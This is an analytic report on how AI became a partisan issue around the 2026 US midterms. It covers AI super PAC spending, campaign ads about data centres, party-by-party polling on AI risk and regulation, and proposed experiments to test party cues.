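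Leading the Future looks hostile to Democrats in these figures, and Public First looks like a Democratic group, largely because of one Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million there against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Sataua puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, while Sledge's lower total for the two networks implies about $13 million. On either figure, Public First had spent more on Republicans than on all Democrats other than Bores.

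Both networks kept supporting candidates in both parties until the election. By early November, Leading the Future had sent $20 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms. In one Florida House race, it backed the Democrat, while Public First spent more than three times as much supporting his Republican opponent. A voter there who knew which network backed each candidate would have linked the Republican with AI safety.

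AI-linked gifts to party organisations leaned towards Republicans. A mid-2026 list by Citation Needed includes $3.9 million to a fundraising committee for House Republicans and $2.4 million to the Republican National Committee. The main super PAC for Senate Democrats received $2.1 million. Companies may have been giving to whichever party held power, in which case these gifts should shift towards Democrats now that they have won Congress.

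### What the money bought

The table shows the New York primary and some of the competitive races in November, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group promoting data centres, $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
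| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $0.26 million for the Democrat; Public First, $0.86 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $0.6 million against the Republican | Democrat won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $0.59 million for the Republican | Republican conceded |
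| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $0.27 million for the Republican | Republican won |

AI policy was most clearly the reason for the spending in New York, but even there the result is hard to interpret. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters were not choosing between a candidate who cared about the issue and one who did not. Leading the Future saw its target defeated but did not gain an obvious ally.

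In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, used the AI groups' money as an argument against her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". It is unclear whether the nickname or the money lost Graham votes, because Democrats did well across the country that night and many Republicans who had no help from AI groups also lost.

The networks' success in primaries is also weak evidence of influence. In *Election results*, White counts 88 seats where crypto and AI groups spent money in primaries and finds that they got the result they wanted in 80. But White also describes how these groups give modest sums to near-certain winners, which buys goodwill and raises their success rate.

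After New York, the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Sataua reports that Leading the Future had $34 million in hand in late October but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may understate the effect of money on politicians' positions. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of attack ads, that effect doesn't appear in the filings, and Leading the Future still has about $20 million with which to threaten others. But such threats become less effective when the targeted candidates win. White makes this point about the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million in a failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

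### Campaigning against the industry's money

Candidates' own ads carried more information about AI and the parties than the industry's ads did, but the available counts give different estimates of how much the parties differed.

NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) used data from the advertising firm AdImpact to count every ad in races for Congress and governor that mentioned data centres. AdImpact (2026) published a narrower count of broadcast ads in which data centres were a main issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted campaigns that used what it calls "tech accountability" messages.

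| Source and measure | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, spending on ads mentioning data centres | January to August | Over $21 million | Over $22 million |
| NPR, number of those ads | January to August | 127 | 67 |
| AdImpact, share of broadcast spending on ads about data centres | To August | 73% | 26% |
| Tech Oversight, campaigns using its search terms | July to October | 125 | 28 |

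In NPR's count, Republicans spent slightly more than Democrats, but on about half as many ads. Republicans may also have mentioned data centres more often in ads mainly about something else, and AdImpact's count would leave those ads out. NPR found that both parties mostly made the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills.

Tech Oversight's ratio of more than four to one probably overstates the difference. The organisation campaigns against large technology companies and urges Democrats to keep using the message. When searching online ads, it gave priority to candidates and to prominent groups such as the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly supports Democrats. Its search terms also included "surveillance" and "kids online", and none of the terms it lists refers to catastrophic risk.

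Its examples still show what Democrats added to the complaint about electricity bills. In North Carolina, one ad attacked a Republican over support from an AI super PAC. Others linked Republicans to Elon Musk, to tax breaks for technology companies and to the industry's gifts for Trump's new White House ballroom. A voter who saw these ads could conclude that AI companies sided with Republicans, even though Leading the Future was also funding Democrats.

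The attacks were part of a wider campaign about corruption. Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) reports that federal ads discussed government ethics more in the 2026 general election than in any other cycle since 2012, and that pro-Democratic advertisers drove the increase. Voters may therefore remember AI money as one example of corruption and learn little about the technology's risks.

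### What happens when voters suspect their own party

Attacks on a party's donors are usually meant to lose the party votes. They could also make its supporters less willing to follow it on the issue. Robison tested the second effect in four experiments with Americans who identified with or leaned towards a party.

Participants read about a proposal either to transfer air traffic control to a private nonprofit or to change state taxes. One group read nothing about the parties' positions. A second read that their own party supported the proposal and the other party opposed it. A third read the same, and also that lobbying or donations were behind their party's position. In most versions, an analyst called the donations "a huge down payment".

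In the first three experiments combined, learning that their party supported the proposal raised people's support by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The information about lobbying or donors cut that effect roughly in half, even when the party took its usual side on taxes. People still expected the policy to have good results. Robison attributes this to people's dislike of being used by self-serving leaders, even when they might benefit from the policy.

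The third experiment, with 2,460 people, varied who had influenced the party. Among Republicans, donations from companies reduced the cue's effect by 0.12 and donations from labour unions reduced it by 0.08. Among Democrats, the reductions were 0.04 for companies, which could be due to chance, and 0.05 for unions. Company donations thus reduced the effect more among Republicans, even though Republicans trusted companies more than Democrats did.

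In a fourth experiment, in September 2020, the information about donors barely reduced the cue's effect. The cue raised support by 0.12 without the information and by 0.10 with it. Robison suggests that people were keener to defend their side at the height of a presidential campaign, or already had firmer views on taxes by then. With all four experiments combined, the information still halved the cue's effect.

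If these results carry over to AI, a Republican leader who opposes AI rules will persuade fewer Republican voters once those voters believe AI companies paid for the position. The same could happen to Democratic leaders who support rules Anthropic wants. Critics of Public First already suggest that Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its business.

But Robison's participants heard about the donors from watchdog groups or a nonpartisan analyst, while Republicans in 2026 often heard about them from Democratic candidates, whom they had reason to distrust. The warning would probably be more persuasive from a Republican such as Josh Hawley or Ron DeSantis.

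Even if the warning weakens a party's cue, the partisan gap may not shrink. Suppose a Republican leader's opposition to a testing rule lowers support by 8 points among Republicans and has no effect on Democrats, so the gap grows by 8 points. If news about the leader's donors halves the effect on Republicans but raises Democrats' support by 4 points, because they see the rule as a way to resist Republican donors, the gap still grows by 8 points. Robison did not test how supporters of the other party react, so his experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

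### How news coverage carries party cues

Most voters learn about donors and about politicians' positions from the news, so editors' choices affect which cues voters receive. If an article about a dangerous AI model quotes only engineers, readers may become worried without learning anything about the parties.

Merkley and Stecula's study of climate coverage suggests that the mix of politicians quoted also matters. If stories about AI risk quote four worried Democrats for every worried Republican, readers may see concern about AI as a Democratic position, even if Republican politicians are just as worried.

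News outlets can divide their audiences without quoting politicians, by defining the problem differently. A conservative channel might cover AI mainly as a race with China, and a liberal one might cover it as a story about corporate power. Each audience would then connect AI with an issue that a different party owns. Viewers who see AI as a race are likely to ask whether a safety rule would slow the country down, while those who see it as a matter of corporate power are likely to ask whether the rule is strict enough.

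*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) provides an early baseline for American media coverage of AI and the cues that elites gave the public about it. Mitts and Raviv also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied the content and source of a media message, to separate the influence of an argument from that of the person making it. They chose three prominent themes from the previous year's coverage: racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Loss of human control was not among them. Repeating the analysis on coverage from late 2026 could show whether that danger had become more prominent and whether politicians had become the main people warning about it.

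Reports on the midterms gave audiences conflicting cues about AI and the parties. In September, NPR reported that both parties were attacking data centres. The reporter Clara Ence Morse told PBS that AI policy "hasn't quite developed a Republican Party line and a Democratic Party line yet." The day after the election, the summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. These are only a few stories, but they illustrate how an election result can link an issue to one party even when both campaigned on it.

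### How divided coverage can rearrange social networks

Differences in coverage may also change whom people hear from. Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021) built a computer model of this in *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades*. In their model, each person follows a news source that suits their politics but usually hears about a story first from social contacts, and reacts to it if enough of them do. The person later checks the news source. If it treats the story as unimportant, the person feels misled and may cut ties with a contact who passed the story on.

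A liberal outlet might heavily cover a hack by AI agents while a conservative outlet ignores it. A conservative who shared the story because a liberal friend was alarmed might later decide that the friend overreacts, and unfollow them. Over many such stories, the network in the model sorts by politics even though nobody in it knows anyone else's political identity. People also miss more of the news they would have considered important.

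Data on who followed whom on Twitter support the model. People in more divided news environments lost ties across political lines at a higher rate than they would have by chance. The data are observational, so other differences between these people could explain some of the losses.

In the *PNAS Nexus* model of dislike between parties, hearing less from the other side can preserve agreement on a rule that most voters in both parties already favour. Fewer ties across party lines therefore need not turn one party against AI safety, but they would make it harder for a warning that starts in one party to reach the other.

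### Signs of lock-in in money and coverage

An observer can measure how one-sided a donor network is by subtracting its support for Democrats from its support for Republicans and dividing by the total:

one-sidedness = (R − D) / (R + D)

The score is 1 if all the money supports Republicans, −1 if it all supports Democrats and 0 if the split is even. Leading the Future scores (9.3 − 7.2) / 16.5 = 0.13 on the mid-2026 figures, close to an even split. Public First scores −0.54, but without its money for Bores it would score between about 0.3 and 0.8, on the Republican side. Because one race can reverse the sign, the observer should calculate the score separately for primaries and general elections, and check whether it changes without the largest race.

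If Leading the Future's score moved close to 1 and Public First's close to −1 in two elections in a row, the money would have sorted by party. An observer could check whether politicians were also punished for breaking with their party by comparing members of Congress who voted against their party on AI with similar members who did not, and counting how often each group faced a primary challenger backed by AI money.

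There was little sign of such a penalty in 2026. By midyear, Leading the Future had spent nothing against Republicans, although several had opposed the president on state AI laws. Its main target was a Democrat who supported regulation, which discouraged Democrats from taking up the issue rather than committing them to it. A clearer sign of lock-in would be Leading the Future spending heavily to defeat a Republican who voted for AI rules, or Public First withdrawing from Republican primaries because no candidate would accept its help.

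Researchers could sample news stories about AI every few months and record each politician quoted, along with their party and position. Partisan lock-in would be more likely if Republicans who support AI rules and Democrats who oppose them disappeared from the coverage. To compare how outlets define the problem, researchers should look at reports of the same event, such as a hack by AI agents. Otherwise, they could mistake differences in which events outlets cover for differences in how outlets define the problem.

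Filings and news archives don't show what voters noticed about donors' actions or the news coverage. To find out, researchers could ask voters which party AI companies support, with "both" and "don't know" among the answers. If most people answered "Republicans" while the companies were still funding both parties, Democratic ads and news coverage would be a likelier explanation than the donations.

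## How far American voters have divided over AI

Since 2024, Democrats and Republicans have diverged on whether they trust AI companies. Democrats have also come to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, reversing the earlier pattern. Voters in the two parties mostly agree that AI is developing too fast and needs rules, although one poll in September 2026 found a wide gap between them on how serious its risks are.

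### Questions asked more than once

Few pollsters have repeated a question about AI and published the answers by party. The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the results up to June 2025, and Tech Brew (2025) gives the size of the earlier gap. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares confidence in government and companies in 2024 and February 2026.

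All samples below are of American adults, and each party's figures include independents who lean towards it. A minus sign means Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give the answer.

| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 31% | About 46% | About −15 points |
| | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 points |
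| | June 2025 (5,023 adults) | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 points |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 point |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |

The gap between the parties shifted most on confidence in the government, by 29 points, and the party that had been less confident became the more confident one. On companies, the gap shifted by 13 points, from almost nothing to a clear division. It shifted by about as much on concern about AI, where an earlier gap closed.

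The answers about companies are a clear case of sorting, since 59% of all adults lacked confidence in AI companies in both years. Overall confidence in the government also changed little, even as the parties swapped positions. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters in an early 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in 2023. But 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident, compared with 36% of all voters.

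### Concern about AI and its risks

Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, because someone could be more concerned only about minor problems, such as badly written customer service emails. The share who were more concerned than excited had reached 52% by June 2026, according to the survey firm SSRS.

Majorities in both parties also think AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said so, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans held this view. In another YouGov poll in July, the figures were 68% and 56%. The drop in both parties probably comes from a difference in the answer options. The three answers about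 pace added up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, which suggests that only the July poll let people say they were unsure. For the same reason, the small rise in the gap between the parties, from 9 points to 12, may not be real.

In 2025, Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to expect harm from AI. The gap was 9 points for harm to the environment, 6 points for harm to the economy and 7 points for harm to them personally, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. Environmental concern grew over the following year, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes the parties as united on it.

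YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows the widest gap on risk itself, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". Interviews began on 18 September, four days after Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, so his posts may have widened the gap. But these figures count only people with strong concerns, and Democrats and Republicans may differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. In the *Trump and AI* poll, which began the day after the posts, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation.

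Republican and Democratic voters also seem to differ over what they would give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll from that month in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to put staying ahead first. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to choose speed.

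Republicans may care more about the AI race with China than Democrats do because mentioning China turns AI into a national security issue. A belief that the United States is further behind seems a less likely reason. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more Republicans (17%) than Democrats (9%) thought the country was ahead of China in AI, although more people in each party thought China was ahead.

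### Support for rules

Polls on AI regulation show very different partisan gaps, partly because of their wording. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a survey for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey. *National AI Toplines* comes from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group.

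| Poll and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025, 1,000 registered voters | There should be more regulation of AI | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| Demand Progress, November 2025, 2,257 likely voters | New models should have to meet national safety standards before release | 87% | 82% | 5 points |
| Demand Progress, same poll | More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
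| Demand Progress, same poll | States should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |

The questions in the first and last rows look similar, but the gap in the last is six times as large. Sampling error is too small to explain this. The Navigator survey asked what should happen, while Annenberg asked people to judge what the government, then run by Trump, had done so far. A Republican who wanted more rules but approved of the president could easily answer that the government had done "about the right amount", as 39% of Republicans did.

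Differences in how people expect AI to turn out explain little of the 24-point gap between the parties on regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 35% of Republicans. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. But if Democrats and Republicans with the same expectations had given the same answers about regulation, the difference in expectations would have produced a gap of only about 4 points. The other 20 must come from something else, such as views of the administration or of government in general.

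General views of regulation have not carried over fully to AI, which many Republicans evidently treated as an exception. Demand Progress asked the same people whether they worried more that government would regulate business too much or too little, and 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans worried more about too little. That gap of 40 points shrank to 9 when the question was about AI.

Arguments against regulating AI do not seem to remove Republican support for it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) reported that majorities of both parties favoured five proposals before Congress, even though they found the argument that rules could harm innovation persuasive.

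### Blocking state AI laws

Much of the polling on whether Congress should block state AI laws comes from groups that oppose the idea, including Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 people, with extra samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Nationally, 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

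Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with a randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who wanted to block state laws lost support among voters of both parties. In the most Democratic states, Republican voters preferred such candidates.

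This fits poorly with the idea that Republican voters simply follow the president, since his position did worst where he is most popular. Perhaps Republicans in Democratic states want Congress to overrule legislatures they dislike, while those in Republican states trust their own. The sponsor's involvement matters less for this comparison than for the national total, because people in every state answered the same questions. Even so, people's answers about what would change their vote are a poor guide to how they will vote.

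### Trust in particular companies

The partisan gap in corporate reputation varies widely by company. Axios reports that OpenAI's score in an annual reputation survey was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic in 2026 was 1 point. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). These gaps are differences in reputation scores, so they are not comparable with Pew's figures, which measure the share of people who hold a view.

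Democrats do not seem to have turned against the technology itself, because Anthropic's reputation did not suffer among them as some other AI companies' reputations did. One difference is that Anthropic had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Voters may therefore be judging AI companies partly by how close they seem to the president, as car buyers did with Tesla. But Anthropic is only one company, and its reputation for caution could also appeal to voters in both parties. It ranked 15th of 100 companies overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

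Most Democrats and most Republicans in the Demand Progress poll distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, but the gap was wide, at 78% to 58%.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

People's beliefs about how AI affects the economy may be one source of these divisions. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, an earlier version of a 2026 *Public Opinion Quarterly* article by Sophie Borwein and her co-authors, reports on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Respondents answered questions about AI's effects on prices, product quality and jobs, and about whether it would assist workers or replace them.

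The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by patterns in their answers. For example, it would group together people who tend to say that AI will raise prices, worsen products and replace workers. They found four types of belief. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes two very different ones. One group expects AI to help workers and bring consumers lower prices and better products, while another expects companies to replace workers' skills and harm consumers.

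People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs also followed existing party lines, and Borwein and her co-authors conclude that politicians could easily exploit them.

The findings suggest that Democrats and Republicans are predisposed to disagree about AI's effect on jobs, although they may have picked up some of these beliefs from their party's leaders. The survey was about economic effects, and someone who expects AI to raise wages may still fear that people will lose control of it.

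### Whether party cues caused the changes

The timing suggests that cues about AI were not the main cause of the reversal in trust in government. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans did not, a gap of 18 points. Trump had repealed President Biden's AI order by then, but had not yet signed his order against state AI laws or called AI risk a hoax. People probably trusted the government more on AI because their own party was running it. The question did not exactly match the one from 2024, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

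The change in concern began even earlier. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but Trump's statements can't explain the 15 points that came by 2023, when Biden was president. The 9-point fall in that share among Republicans between 2023 and 2025 fits Trump's return to office better, and Axios suggests that his embrace of AI may have reassured some of them.

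Voters' general feelings about the president strongly affect their answers whenever a question mentions him. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, although the same respondents were only 7 points apart on putting safety first. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested, but only a point smaller than the gap on prescription drug prices.

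Differences in how often Republicans and Democrats use AI are too small to explain much of the difference in their opinions about it. In the Annenberg survey, 25% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats used AI almost every day, while 12% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats had not used it in the past month. Even if frequency of use completely determined people's opinions, these differences could produce a partisan gap of at most about 7 points.

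Job fears are a stronger rival explanation. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI. If that worry made someone 30 points more likely to want regulation, this 18-point difference would add about 5 points to the partisan gap in support for regulation. Age probably matters less, although young adults lean Democratic. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park 2026) reports that their concern is rising. In the Harris data, 42% of the youngest adults expected AI to harm their job prospects, compared with 33% to 39% of older generations. Even if the share of young adults were 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, this would add less than 2 points to the partisan gap in job fears.

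The change of president therefore explains the shift in trust in government better than cues about AI do, and it probably contributed to the shift in trust in companies. Cues are most plausible as an explanation for the September gap on how serious the risks are, but the only evidence for this is that the dates coincide.

### Why existing experiments do not settle the question

No published experiment appears to have randomly told people where party leaders stand on the dangers of advanced AI and then measured their opinions of those dangers. Mitts and Raviv's study comes close because it varied the source of messages about AI, but its themes did not include loss of human control.

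Other experiments vary something besides a party's AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and asked whether the development of powerful AI should pause, so it shows how people react to a party's misuse of AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied whether 2,142 Americans read about good or bad environmental effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run from August to November 2026, asks people to reflect on aspects of their identity before they divide $100 among four organisations.

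In another part of their survey, Toscano and Stone showed voters statements about AI by people including Senator Hawley and Sam Altman, but removed the speakers' names to avoid biasing reactions. If they had shown the names to a random half of respondents, they could have measured the speakers' influence by comparing the two halves.

The Demand Progress poll named Trump in some questions, but it cannot isolate the effect of that cue on Democrats' answers. At first, 57% of Democrats said states should be allowed to make their own laws. Later in the poll, Democrats were told that the bill to block state laws came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, and 70% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. The 13-point difference cannot be attributed to Trump's name because the question had also changed from what policy people wanted to what their leaders should do. No comparable group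 of Democrats answered the second question without his name, and Republicans were not asked it.

When a later question gave both parties' arguments about putting the measure into a defence bill, the gap was 33 points, compared with 10 when no party was named. Here too, the pollsters changed several things at once. Some respondents may have objected to using a defence bill, whatever they thought of state laws.

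### An experiment that would test party cues

A better experiment would show everyone the same two views and change only the names attached to them. One view is that fears of AI destroying humanity are a hoax, and the other is that outside experts should check the safety of advanced AI. Given Trump's posts and the accord, researchers could truthfully connect him with either view, as Barber and Pope did with his liberal and conservative positions.

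| Group | Name attached to the "hoax" view | Name attached to the "outside checks" view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Trump | None |
| 3 | None | Trump |
| 4 | None | Leading Democrats |

Afterwards, everyone would answer separate questions on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether the law should require safety tests, and whether they trust AI companies. If Republicans became less worried in group 2 and more supportive of testing in group 3, they would be following Trump in both directions. Group 4 would show whether Democratic support for outside checks makes Republicans less supportive of them.

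The experiment would have to be large. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d on a yes-or-no question if each group had roughly 16 × p(1 − p) / d² people, where p is the share who say yes. For a 5-point effect and an evenly divided public, that is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 people per group, or 12,800 in total for four groups in each of two parties. Asking people's opinions before the experiment as well as after would reduce the number needed, but might make them reluctant to change their answers.

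Many respondents will already have heard Trump's views, so researchers should ask at the end whether respondents knew them beforehand. Researchers should also repeat the questions a month later, since the effects of cues often fade.

Even then, the experiment would show what cues can do now, not what caused the changes since 2024. Explaining future changes would require a panel survey that starts before leaders take new positions. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes plans by Beatrice Magistro, one of Borwein's co-authors, to run four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months. The project will track beliefs about jobs, wages and prices, so researchers would need to add questions about catastrophic risk and where people think the parties stand.
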